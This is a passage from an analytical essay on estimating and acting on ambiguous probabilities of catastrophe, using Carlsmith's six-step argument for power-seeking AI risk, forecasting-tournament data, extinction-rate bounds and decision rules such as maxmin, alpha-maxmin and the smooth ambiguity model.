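In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. The report's reviewers disagreed far more widely. Daniel Kokotajlo's total was 65%, while the philosopher David Thorstad's was 0.00002%, mainly because he gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%.

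The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. Their median for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the premises. Multiplying the medians for each premise need not give the median for the whole argument, just as adding medians need not give the median of a sum.

Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics. Without it, the gap between the totals narrows from about twenty-five-fold to tenfold (5.4% versus 0.5%). A decision maker could therefore leave the sixth premise out of the set of priors and judge separately how bad it would be for humanity to lose power.

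### Multiplying the ranges

The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all six premises are true:

P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

The rule doesn't require the premises to be independent, because each factor already takes the earlier premises into account.

If each of Carlsmith's figures could be 10 percentage points too high or too low, with a cap at 100%, their product could range from 1.6% to 12.7%. A maxmin decision maker would then pay up to $127 billion for the measure in the running example, compared with $51 billion at the original figures.

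The upper end of the total is 7.8 times the lower end, although no single step's upper end is more than 1.7 times its lower end. The steps' ratios multiply to give the total's ratio, so steps with low probabilities widen the range most. Using fewer steps doesn't necessarily narrow it. Carlsmith also gives a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Moving all three up or down by 10 points gives a range of 1.4% to 10.1%, which is proportionally almost as wide because 10 points is half of the 20% probability.

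When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for all six premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

Learning that one step has happened raises both ends of the range but reduces the ratio between them. AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, and someone who now treats Carlsmith's first premise as settled would get a total of 7.9% from his other figures, or 2.9% to 16.9% with the 10-point margins. But that person should also reconsider those other figures because, for example, if powerful AI arrives early, researchers will have had less time to make it safe.

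### When the probabilities are not conditional

Experts often estimate each step on its own, without assuming the earlier ones. Multiplying such figures is correct only if the steps are independent. If nobody knows how they are related, the probability that all n steps happen can lie anywhere between the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n steps) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The probability of the catastrophe reaches its upper bound when every other step happens whenever the least likely one does, and its lower bound when the steps coincide as rarely as possible.

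Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that someone releases an engineered pathogen and a 30% chance that the medical response to the next pandemic fails. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 3%. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 10%, so the most a maxmin decision maker would pay rises from $30 billion to $100 billion. If Carlsmith's six figures had been unconditional, the chance of all six events happening could have been anywhere from zero to 40%.

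A little information about how the steps are connected narrows the range a lot. If the forecaster adds that a release would make failure more likely, but at most twice as likely, the range shrinks to between 3% and 6%. Troffaes describes the general method, which treats every stated probability as a constraint and finds the lowest and highest probabilities of catastrophe that satisfy them all. With a finite number of outcomes, this is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve easily.

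### Mixing answers from different experts

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. Expert A gives the first step a probability of 90% and the second, if the first happens, 10%. Expert B gives them 10% and 90%. Both experts therefore put the catastrophe at 9%. If an analyst records only the range for each step, 10% to 90%, and multiplies the low ends together and the high ends together, the range for the catastrophe becomes 1% to 81%. A maxmin decision maker would then pay up to $810 billion, although either expert's 9% would justify only $90 billion.

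Two of Carlsmith's reviewers came close to this pattern. The philosopher David Wallace gave the first premise 10% and the fourth 95%, while an anonymous reviewer gave them 90% and 10%. Multiplying each reviewer's answers through the fifth premise, humanity's loss of power, gives 1.7% for Wallace and 3.2% for the anonymous reviewer. Multiplying the lower of the two answers at every step, and then the higher, gives a range of 0.1% to 49%.

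The effect is smaller for Carlsmith and the superforecasters, whose range widens from 0.2% to 5.1% before the split into steps to 0.1% to 10.3% after it. It disappears if one person gives the higher answer at every step, as Kokotajlo does compared with Carlsmith.

The wide range is sometimes justified. Suppose the first step is that a company builds a dangerous system and the second is that governments fail to contain it. An AI researcher may be right about the first and a security specialist about the second. If being wrong about one step is not evidence of being wrong about the other, the decision maker has no reason to rule out combining A's 90% for the first step with B's 90% for the second. The same kind of mixing produces the rectangular sets that keep maxmin choices consistent over time.

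In other cases an expert's answers belong together. A might count any unintended behaviour as a dangerous system, which makes the first step likely and the second unlikely. B might count only systems that could overpower an army, which makes the first step unlikely and the second likely. They could agree about the world and differ only about where the first step ends. Mixing their answers would combine A's loose definition with B's strict one, so the 81% would not be the probability of anything. Carlsmith warns that people who disagree about one of his premises may not have the same thing in mind, and thinks the probability of the final loss of power is less ambiguous.

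A joint set that contains each expert's complete distribution fixes this. Its convex hull gives A and B's catastrophe a probability of exactly 9%, because both experts assign it 9% and so does any average of their distributions. As with forecasts of several risks, such a set cannot be built from published medians alone.

### Credal networks

Real paths to catastrophe branch, and a disaster can follow even if an early step does not happen. A Bayesian network represents this as a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events it influences. Each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of outcomes of the events pointing to it. A credal network has the same structure but allows sets of probabilities in the tables, so it yields a set of joint distributions over all the events.

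A forecaster from Samotsvety, the forecasting group, estimated the chance that AI causes over a million deaths in a single year within the next ten. The forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving in that period, and put the chance of such a disaster at 70% with it and 20% without it. The total is

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%.

A chain that stopped whenever superintelligence failed to arrive would have counted only the 28% from the branch where it arrives. Replacing the three estimates with ranges turns this into a small credal network. Suppose the chance of superintelligence is 30–50%, the chance of disaster with it is 50–80%, and the chance of disaster without it is 10–30%. The total chance of disaster then runs from 22% to 55%. The worst case has the highest chance of superintelligence, because superintelligence makes the disaster more likely. In larger networks, an event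 can raise the risk on one branch and lower it on another, so a computer may have to search many combinations to find the ends of the range.

A credal network can still mix A's answers with B's. If the analyst lets each table vary separately, the range is again 1% to 81%. To keep each expert's answers together, the analyst can add a variable for which expert is right and make every table depend on it. Choosing A's figure in one table then requires using A's figures in all the others.

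In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built simplified Bayesian networks for the risk of human extinction from AI. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their forecasts, and turned the answers into 75 questions. The experts had answered different questions, so the researchers could not calculate the whole tree from any one person's figures. Instead, they multiplied the experts' average probability of extinction, 17%, by the average factor by which each event would change a forecast. They caution that results based on such averages can differ considerably from calculations for each person. The published tree is therefore a poor source for a joint set, though the method could produce one if every expert answered every question.

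### Distributions instead of ranges

Multiplying the upper ends assumes that every step's probability could be at its highest at once. An analyst who thinks this unlikely can give each step a probability distribution and simulate the overall probability. If Carlsmith's six figures vary independently within their 10-point margins, with every value equally likely, about 90% of the simulated results fall between roughly 3% and 7%, compared with the full range of 1.6% to 12.7%.

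Samotsvety narrowed a range by sampling when estimating the chance that a large volcanic eruption occurs near a very large city. They divided 9 to 30 dangerous volcanoes by a total of 500 to 1,500 and got 0.84% to 4.29%, whereas the most extreme combinations give 0.6% to 6%. Their result matches what two independent lognormal distributions would produce, but the estimate doesn't show that the two counts are independent. Carlsmith also tried sampling, and notes that it narrows the range but misses some kinds of correlation.

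Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, applied the idea to disagreement between people. Bates asked 42 readers of forums that discuss AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that human-level AI is invented. In each of 5,000 simulations, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers. The median risk of catastrophe was just under 3% and the mean was 9.65%, with about 5% of simulations giving a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline figure, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%.

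The figures differ because a single low answer makes the whole product low, even if the other answers are high. Suppose there are two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but the 81% raises their mean to 25%.

Mixing A's and B's answers also produces these totals, so drawing each step separately discards the connections between a person's answers. If A and B are the only experts, their own totals average 9%, but mixing raises the average to 25%. If one expert had said 90% twice and the other 10% twice, their own totals would average 41%, and mixing would lower the average to 25%. The distortion was apparently small in Bates's survey. Keeping each respondent's answers together gave a geometric mean of 2.3%, and Bates attributed the gap between the two methods'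 results to missing data.

An expected-utility maximiser bets according to the mean of such a distribution. If the simulations represent the decision maker's own uncertainty, the measure in the running example is therefore worth up to $97 billion, not the $16 billion calculated from the headline figure.

Bates argues that any single summary hides useful information. If a house has either a 1% or a 50% yearly risk of fire, depending on who did the wiring, the homeowner should find out who did it. This is a good reason to look at the whole distribution, but a survey of single numbers may not reveal that distribution. A commenter on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, pointed out that one respondent may answer 50% because a risk is truly a coin flip, and another because it is either 1% or 99%.

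Even with distributions, the decision maker still has to choose a set. If the decision maker trusts the distributions completely, they reduce to one credence, and maxmin adds nothing. If not, the decision maker must say which distributions are admissible. Taking the middle 90% of Bates's simulations as the set would put the upper probability at about 50%, but the choice of 90% would be as arbitrary as any other trimming rule. The low end is also sensitive to extreme answers. When Bates removed the most extreme tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

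### Do long chains push the total too low?

Critics' main complaint about long chains is the multiple-stage fallacy. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they give later steps probabilities that are too low. They may also be reluctant to write down very high probabilities. Someone who should give each of six steps 95% but never goes above 80% gets at most 26% for the whole chain, instead of 74%.

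Nate Soares, whose own estimate of the risk was above 77%, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the chain should be reversed, because survival requires many things to go right. Reluctance to assign high probabilities, which biases the estimate of catastrophe downward in Carlsmith's chain, then biases it upward. If survival takes six successes and nobody gives any of them more than 80%, the probability of catastrophe can't be below about 74%.

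Carlsmith accepts that these biases are real, but replies that a short argument can hide how many things must happen for its conclusion to be true. In the forum discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that refusing to divide claims into parts doesn't solve the problem. His three-premise version also gives about 5%, as does a version framed around avoiding catastrophe. This agreement is weak support, since the same person wrote all three versions after getting used to thinking in six steps, as he admits.

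Bates's survey offers a slightly better test because it also asked for the overall probability directly. The combined direct answer was 23.2%, while multiplying the combined answers for the steps gave 18.7%. For the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Breaking the catastrophe into steps therefore lowered the total by about a quarter at most. The true effect could be larger, since people who answer both kinds of question in one sitting may try to make their answers consistent. An analyst can ask every expert for both figures and have them explain any large gap before adding either figure to the set.

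The other complaint is that a chain omits routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith agrees that his product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Someone might deploy a system that does not look attractive, or build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Kokotajlo's answers to the six premises multiply to 44%, against his total of 65%. Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, raised his estimate from 30% to 35–40% to cover all existential catastrophes involving AI.

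Bates thinks that critics who favour many routes should publish a model with probabilities for them. That would let others check the estimates, but the lack of such a model does not mean that the other routes have zero probability. A commenter suggested taking a weighted average of the results from several model structures. A decision maker who uses a set can instead include a distribution from each structure that seems reasonable, without choosing weights.

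Omitted routes to catastrophe matter more under some decision rules than others. Suppose catastrophes outside Carlsmith's chain have a probability between 0.5% and 3%. They are mutually exclusive with those inside it, so the range of 1.6% to 12.7% becomes 2.1% to 15.7%. Someone following Bewley's rule already had enough reason to buy the $10 billion measure, because the lower probability of 1.6% was above the measure's 1% threshold, and adding routes can only raise it. Under maxmin, the most worth paying rises from $127 billion to $157 billion, so a decision maker who uses the chain alone may spend too little.

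## What happens when some risks are more ambiguous than others?

A government with one budget for several risks has to compare probability ranges of very different widths. Maxmin can lead it to shift money from a danger that is more likely on average to one with a wider range. Whether this happens depends on how much spending can reduce each risk and on how the ranges are connected.

### How wide the ranges are

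The table pairs the superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament with those of specialists in each risk. The biological figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the nuclear ones come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The last column has Toby Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe by 2120.

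| Risk | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction gap (percentage points) | Extinction ratio | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13–12% | 0.38–3% | 2.6 | 8 | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8–3% | 0.01–1% | 1.0 | 100 | 3.3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4–8% | 0.074–0.55% | 0.5 | 7 | 0.1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85–1% | 0.0018–0.01% | 0.01 | 6 | 0.01% |

The range of extinction probabilities is widest for AI when measured in percentage points, but by far the widest for engineered pathogens when measured as a ratio. Only seven biological specialists answered the final survey, so recruiting a few different people could have changed their median a lot.

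The ranking also depends on who estimates each risk. Engineered pathogens rank above nuclear war if each risk is estimated by its own specialists, who are different people for each risk. But Williams reports that superforecasters, and the experts taken as a single group, considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

The two groups differ proportionally more about the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons than about the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. Forecasters have little historical evidence on either. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, while others started from zero because neither bombing killed 10% of humanity. One team noted that such choices can change an estimate by a factor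 of ten or more. Most forecasters also started from zero for attacks with biological weapons. They had more evidence on natural pathogens, and usually put the historical annual chance of one killing over 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1% to 0.5%.

### A limit on natural extinction

For natural extinction, humanity's own survival provides a limit that does not depend on anyone's forecast. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is

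e^(−μt).

At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is less than one in a million, so a rate that high is almost certainly wrong. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, which is a weaker reason to reject the rate. Using the record of the genus *Homo* instead, which is about two million years old, lowers the upper limit on the rate tenfold.

| Evidence | Limit per year | Limit for 2023–2100 | Most a maxmin decision maker would pay |
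|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, near certainty | 1 in 14,000 | 0.56% | $5.6 billion |
| 200,000 years, modest confidence | 1 in 87,000 | 0.09% | $900 million |
| 2 million years, modest confidence | 1 in 870,000 | 0.009% | $90 million |

The last column applies the running example to a measure that works only against natural extinction. Even with the most cautious limit, the measure isn't worth $10 billion.

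The limit holds only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. It does not apply to nuclear weapons, AI or engineered pathogens, and it covers natural hazards only to the extent that modern life has not made them worse. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The limit is still informative in such cases, because anyone who puts extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 per year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger at least 14 times.

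Survivorship bias is another concern, because no one could study a human record that ended early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that humans needed some further development, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. The bias is small if that development could have come early by luck, because under high extinction rates most of the few species that reached it would have done so quickly and would have a short record. In the simplest model, the strictest limit rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This argument fails if early development was almost impossible. They find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

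The geological record fits the limit. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike about once every six million years, and the vast lava eruptions linked to mass extinctions come every 20 to 30 million years. Smaller supereruptions may occur every 17,000 years, which is more often than the limit would allow if each one killed everybody. But humans survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago, and researchers dispute whether the population fell sharply.

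This evidence can provide a better reason for removing estimates from a set than their being extreme. In the reanalysis of individual tournament forecasts, the 95th percentile was 37% for extinction from AI, about 4% for nuclear weapons and 1% for natural hazards other than disease. That 1% is nearly twice the most cautious limit. A forecaster who gave it must lower the estimate unless they think modern conditions have made these hazards much worse. No comparable evidence rules out the 37% for AI.

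### Two causes and one budget

Suppose a government can fund one of two programmes that cost the same. One would cut the probability of catastrophe A by a tenth, and the other would do the same for catastrophe B. Everyone agrees that A has a probability of 2%, but the probability of B could be anything from 0.1% to 3%. The catastrophes are mutually exclusive and equally bad. The table gives the total probability of catastrophe.

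| Probability of B | Fund the programme against A | Fund the programme against B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.90% | 2.09% |
| 1.55% (midpoint) | 3.35% | 3.40% |
| 3% | 4.80% | 4.70% |

A funder who uses the midpoint chooses the programme against A. Under maxmin, the funder compares 4.80% with 4.70% and chooses the programme against B. Under alpha-maxmin, the funder chooses the programme against B only if the weight on the worst case is above about 0.66.

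The result also depends on how far the money lowers each risk. If the programmes cut the two risks by fractions r_A and r_B, maxmin selects B when

r_B × 3% > r_A × 2%,

so the programme against B has to be more than two-thirds as effective as the other. At the midpoint it would have to be about 1.3 times as effective.

Usually r_B is ambiguous too. Suppose the programme against B might cut that risk by anything from zero to 20%, whatever the probability of B. In the worst case for this programme, B has a probability of 3% and the programme achieves nothing, which leaves the total risk at 5%. Under maxmin, the money now goes to the programme against A. Maxmin therefore favours funding work on a risk when the risk's probability is ambiguous, but less so when the work's effectiveness is ambiguous too. Both ambiguities are large for AI, so a wide range of forecasts does not by itself make AI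 the top priority.

The tournament's participants considered more than the probability of catastrophe when they allocated money. Hadshar reports that when they divided an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one. When the superforecasters divided $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on the risks, their final answers gave nuclear risk the largest share. They may have favored AI with the smaller sum because they considered it underfunded at the time. They also thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, which could also have led them to favor it.

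### Why the ranges need a joint set

Suppose one expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 12% and a nuclear one at 4%, and another puts them at 2% and 8%. If the catastrophes are mutually exclusive, the experts' totals are 16% and 10%. A separate interval for each risk would also allow 12% and 8% together, a total of 20%, which is higher than either expert's. A government must choose between a programme that cuts the AI risk by a tenth and one that cuts the nuclear risk by a fifth.

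| Probabilities of AI and nuclear catastrophe | Fund the AI programme | Fund the nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 4% (first expert) | 14.8% | 15.2% |
| 2% and 8% (second expert) | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| 12% and 8% (neither expert) | 18.8% | 18.4% |

With the two experts' own distributions, maxmin selects the AI programme, because its worst-case risk is 14.8%, compared with 15.2% for the nuclear programme. Using a separate interval for each risk adds the combination in the last row, which nobody believes, and maxmin then selects the nuclear programme. Recombining steps within a single risk can change the choice in the same way.

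However, the forecasters in the tournament who rated one risk high tended to rate the others high too. If one expert put the two risks at 12% and 8% and the other put them at 2% and 4%, the two high figures together would be the first expert's view. Separate intervals would then do no harm in a choice between two programmes that only reduce risk. They could still mislead a government considering a measure that lowers one risk and raises the other.

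It is unclear why people who are pessimistic about one risk tend to be pessimistic about others. The risks may share causes, such as reckless governments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that personality plays a part, including a general sense that the world is dangerous. If some people's estimates were five times higher than others' for every risk, the disagreement would affect how much to spend in total but not how to divide a fixed budget. But people also disagree about which risks are larger. Ord thinks engineered pathogens are 33 times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk is seven times higher for nuclear weapons than for engineered pathogens.

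The speed of AI progress also links the risks. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe from any cause as well as one from AI, and calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The experts' median share for AI by 2100 was 67% if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. With rapid progress, the median probabilities were 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, which leaves 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the median for AI was 2%, which at a share of 30% also leaves nearly 5% for everything else. Someone who accepted these figures would consider AI twice as dangerous as all other causes together if progress is rapid, but less than half as dangerous if it is slow. A joint set should therefore contain a pair of probabilities for each scenario.

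The categories also overlap. Experts who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial on their own. If someone used AI to design a deadly virus, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under engineered pathogens. Adding the top of the AI range to the top of the pathogen range could then count the same disaster twice.

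### Dividing money between causes

Ambiguity aversion can be a reason to split a budget, but only if the probabilities constrain each other. Suppose two experts agree that the total risk is 10%, but one attributes 8 points to AI and 2 to nuclear war, and the other does the reverse. Spending the whole budget on either risk cuts that risk by a tenth, and spending half cuts it by a twentieth. Spending everything on AI then lowers the total by 0.8 points according to the first expert but only 0.2 according to the second. An even split lowers it by 0.5 points according to both, so an even split is best under maxmin. If both risks could be 8% at once, splitting would have no advantage, because in that worst case every division of the budget lowers the total by 0.8 points.

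A donor's best choice also depends on how others spend. If most money is going to AI, a small donor who cares about the total risk should give everything to nuclear programmes, because the worst case is then the one in which nuclear war is the larger danger.

Many donors instead care about the difference their own gift makes. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this concern explains why ambiguity aversion seems to favour global health over preventing extinction. Trials show fairly well what bed nets achieve, whereas the effect of a gift meant to prevent nuclear war or an AI disaster is largely guesswork. The paper makes an exception for asteroid defence, because the evidence puts much tighter limits on estimates of its cost-effectiveness. A donor averse to ambiguity about the difference their gift makes might therefore prefer asteroid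 defence to AI safety, even if they believe AI is far more dangerous.

Aversion to ambiguity about the state of the world leads less directly to this preference. The level of extinction risk is already very ambiguous, and Greaves and colleagues see no particular reason to expect that work on reducing it would make it more so. But someone using maxmin can still reject such work if their set of priors includes one under which the risk is high and the work is useless, as in the example of programme B.

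They also show that two donors who each dislike ambiguity about their own effect can together do worse than they could. Each donor picks one of Ellsberg's two urns, the known one (half black balls, half red) or the unknown one, and someone draws one ball from each urn. The first donor wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the second if the ball from hers is red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and, say, the equivalent of 10.5 with the unknown one. If the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, an alpha-maxmin donor with α above 0.62 picks the known urn. Exactly one donor wins whenever both pick the same urn, so two such donors save 10 lives when they could have saved the equivalent of 10.5 by both picking the unknown urn.

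Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences do not express pure benevolence, but leave open whether something else could justify them. The example depends on the donors' bets being exact opposites. Two AI safety projects could fail for the same reason, and then the ambiguity would remain even if both donors chose the ambiguous option.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has tried to quantify these attitudes in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It models two projects to reduce existential risk, one of which has a higher expected value but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to do harm than the other. Models that give extra weight to the worst estimates of a project's effect sharply reduce the value of this riskier project. At higher levels of ambiguity aversion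 it becomes worse than doing nothing, while a project that is likely to help and unlikely to backfire can remain clearly worthwhile.

The chance of doing harm therefore matters more here than the label "existential risk". So does the assumed duration of the benefit from preventing a catastrophe. If the benefit lasts 10,000 to 100,000 years, the existential-risk projects have 5 to about 100 times the expected value of the next-best options. If it lasts only 100 to 1,000 years, they are comparable in expected value to campaigns against keeping hens in cages. Rethink Priorities presents the models as work in progress, and other inputs could change the ranking.

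### Does maxmin reward ignorance?

Maxmin can seem to favour whichever threat people have studied least. In the example of A and B, suppose research shows that the probability of B is exactly 1.55%, the midpoint of the old range. Maxmin then switches from B to A, although someone using the midpoint would not change their choice. Campaigners who want money for B would have a reason to avoid the research, and a new, unstudied threat could outrank every familiar one.

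One reply is that maxmin's choice depends on the upper probability, not on ignorance as such. If research had narrowed B's range to between 2.5% and 3%, B would have kept its funding, and a well-understood threat with a probability of 5% would outrank both. Research that rules out 3% removes the possibility that the government was guarding against, so it makes sense to move the money. This reply doesn't address the campaigners' incentive, which is a reason for someone other than a cause's advocates to commission the research.

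Another reply is that people who know little about a threat usually know little about how to stop it. Maxmin ranks unproven remedies low, so the money often won't go to a poorly understood threat. But this reply fails for remedies that work against many threats, such as stockpiled food, because their value doesn't depend on understanding any one threat.

Requiring evidence or argument for the upper end of every range also helps. Knowing little about a natural hazard doesn't justify giving it a 10% probability of causing extinction by 2100, because humanity has survived natural hazards for 200,000 years. A new technology has no such record, so someone has to judge which high estimates are reasonable. The objection still largely applies there, since accepting high estimates more readily for one technology than for another could decide which receives the money.

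## How much does the choice of set change the decision?

Under maxmin, six of the constructions from earlier sections support paying $10 billion for the measure in the running example, but they give different answers at $50 billion and $100 billion. The measure cuts the probability of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth, so the three prices correspond to thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10% for the probability of that loss.

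| Construction | Outcome and date | Range | $10 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two group medians | AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38–3% | Buy | Decline | Decline |
| Middle 90% of individual forecasts | AI extinction by 2100 | 0.0001–37% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| Restricted weights on the medians | AI extinction by 2100 | 1.04–2.35% | Buy | Decline | Decline |
| Medians with 5% contamination | AI extinction by 2100 | 0.36–7.85% | Buy | Buy | Decline |
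| IPCC's "very unlikely" | None specified | 0–10% | Buy | Buy | Tie |
| Carlsmith's six steps, with 10-point margins | AI existential catastrophe by 2070 | 1.6–12.7% | Buy | Buy | Buy |

Using individual forecasts instead of group medians makes the biggest difference. Both come from the same tournament and answer the same question, yet the medians justify paying up to $30 billion and the individual forecasts up to $370 billion. Contamination reverses the decision at $50 billion, although it adds no information about AI. The tie at $100 billion exists only because the IPCC chose 10% as a boundary.

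Restricting the weights changes none of the maxmin verdicts at these prices. It does change the verdict at $10 billion under Bewley's rule, which requires the measure to be worth its cost even at the lower probability. Under that rule, only the restricted weights and the six steps justify paying $10 billion, and no construction justifies paying $50 billion.

The six-step row includes a permanent loss of human power without extinction and ends 30 years earlier, so it is not directly comparable. The probability also depends on where the argument stops. Carlsmith's first four premises, which end with a trillion dollars of damage, multiply to about 14%, compared with 5% for all six. The end date can matter too. Hadshar reports that when tournament participants assumed human-level AI by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts'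 was 6% and 7%. Under Bewley's rule, using the later date turns a tie at $10 billion into a clear case for buying.

Even under maxmin, the agreement at $10 billion depends on which forecasters are included. Among the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. A set built from those two figures justifies paying only $2.4 billion. But the expert figure comes from five people, and the superforecasters in this exercise were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers, not at predicting experts' answers.

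### Changing the rule instead of the set

Under alpha-maxmin, the decision maker compares the threshold with α × p_max + (1 − α) × p_min. The table gives this weighted average for a fairly pessimistic and a fairly optimistic decision maker.

| Construction | Maxmin (α = 1) | α = 0.75 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two group medians | 3% | 2.3% | 1.04% |
| Middle 90% of individual forecasts | 37% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
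| Restricted weights | 2.35% | 2.0% | 1.37% |
| 5% contamination | 7.85% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| "Very unlikely" | 10% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Six steps | 12.7% | 9.9% | 4.4% |

At α = 0.75, the verdicts at $50 billion stay the same, but the six steps no longer quite justify $100 billion. At α = 0.25, only the individual forecasts justify $50 billion, and none of the sets justifies $100 billion. A more optimistic rule reduces the influence of the set but doesn't remove it. The highest figure is about 16 times the lowest under maxmin and about nine times the lowest at α = 0.25.

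### Putting weights on the priors

Alpha-maxmin still uses only the two ends of the range, so one extreme prior can have a large effect. The smooth ambiguity model, which Millner and colleagues applied to climate sensitivity, uses every prior. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2002) describes a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed and has some idea how credible each one is. The manager might give one expert a 20% chance of being the best informed, but trust that figure less than the known odds of a lottery.

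In the model's formula, given earlier, the weights wᵢ represent the manager's views about the experts, and the curvature of the function φ represents the distrust. If φ is a straight line, the decision maker averages the priors.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive one convenient form, φ(x) = −(1/a)e^(−ax), where a measures aversion to ambiguity. If L is the loss and pᵢ the probability of catastrophe under prior i, the most worth paying for the measure is

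(1/a) × ln[(w₁e^(aLp₁) + … + wₙe^(aLpₙ)) / (w₁e^(0.9aLp₁) + … + wₙe^(0.9aLpₙ))].

Suppose the set contains the two group medians and one forecaster's 37%. Any weight not given to the 37% is split equally between the medians. The results below are for a = 0.5, with money in trillions of dollars.

| Weight on the 37% prior | Plain average | Smooth model | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the set | $17 billion | $18 billion | $30 billion |
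| 1% | $20 billion | $36 billion | $370 billion |
| 5% | $35 billion | $95 billion | $370 billion |
| 10% | $52 billion | $149 billion | $370 billion |

Under maxmin, the most it is worth paying jumps to $370 billion as soon as the extreme prior enters the set, whereas in the smooth model it rises gradually. When the set contains only the medians, the smooth model adds less than $1 billion to the average. Ilut and Schneider point out that, in general, a little ambiguity matters much less in the smooth model than under maxmin.

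But the decision now depends on the weights. A measure costing $50 billion is worth buying if the 37% prior has a weight of 5%, but not if it has a weight of 1%. The curvature also matters: with a weight of 5%, raising a from 0.5 to 1 increases the most worth paying from $95 billion to $229 billion.

In theory, a person's bets on which prior is right would reveal the weights, but nobody could settle a bet on whether the superforecasters or the AI experts were right about extinction. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) give the model another foundation. They also study the special case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities, which is hard to believe about an event that can happen only once.

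Experiments offer some guidance on φ. Berger and Bosetti found that their subjects' aversion to ambiguity fell in absolute terms as the payoffs grew, whereas an exponential φ keeps it constant. But the bets were for prizes such as €15 or €25, so the results are weak evidence about decisions involving trillions of dollars.

The source of a disagreement can also change how a person reacts to it. In an example from *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), a patient asks two doctors and two friends about the chance of being in good health. If the doctors both say 50% while the friends say 20% and 80%, the patient uses a range of 47% to 53% and acts on the favourable end, so a bet on good health is worth 53% of the prize. If the estimates are swapped, so that the doctors disagree and the friends both say 50%, the range is 38% to 62% and the patient acts on the unfavourable end, so the bet is worth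 38%. To apply this to extinction risk, someone would first have to decide which forecasters should play the doctors' role.

### Penalising implausible priors

Variational preferences attach a penalty to each prior instead of a weight. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, give each option the value

V(f) = min over P of {E_P[u(f)] + c(P)}.

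The penalty c(P) is never negative, and at least one prior has a penalty of zero. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero for every prior in the set and infinite for every other prior. The rule that Ghirri and colleagues apply to collections of models is another special case, in which the penalty grows with a prior's distance from the nearest model.

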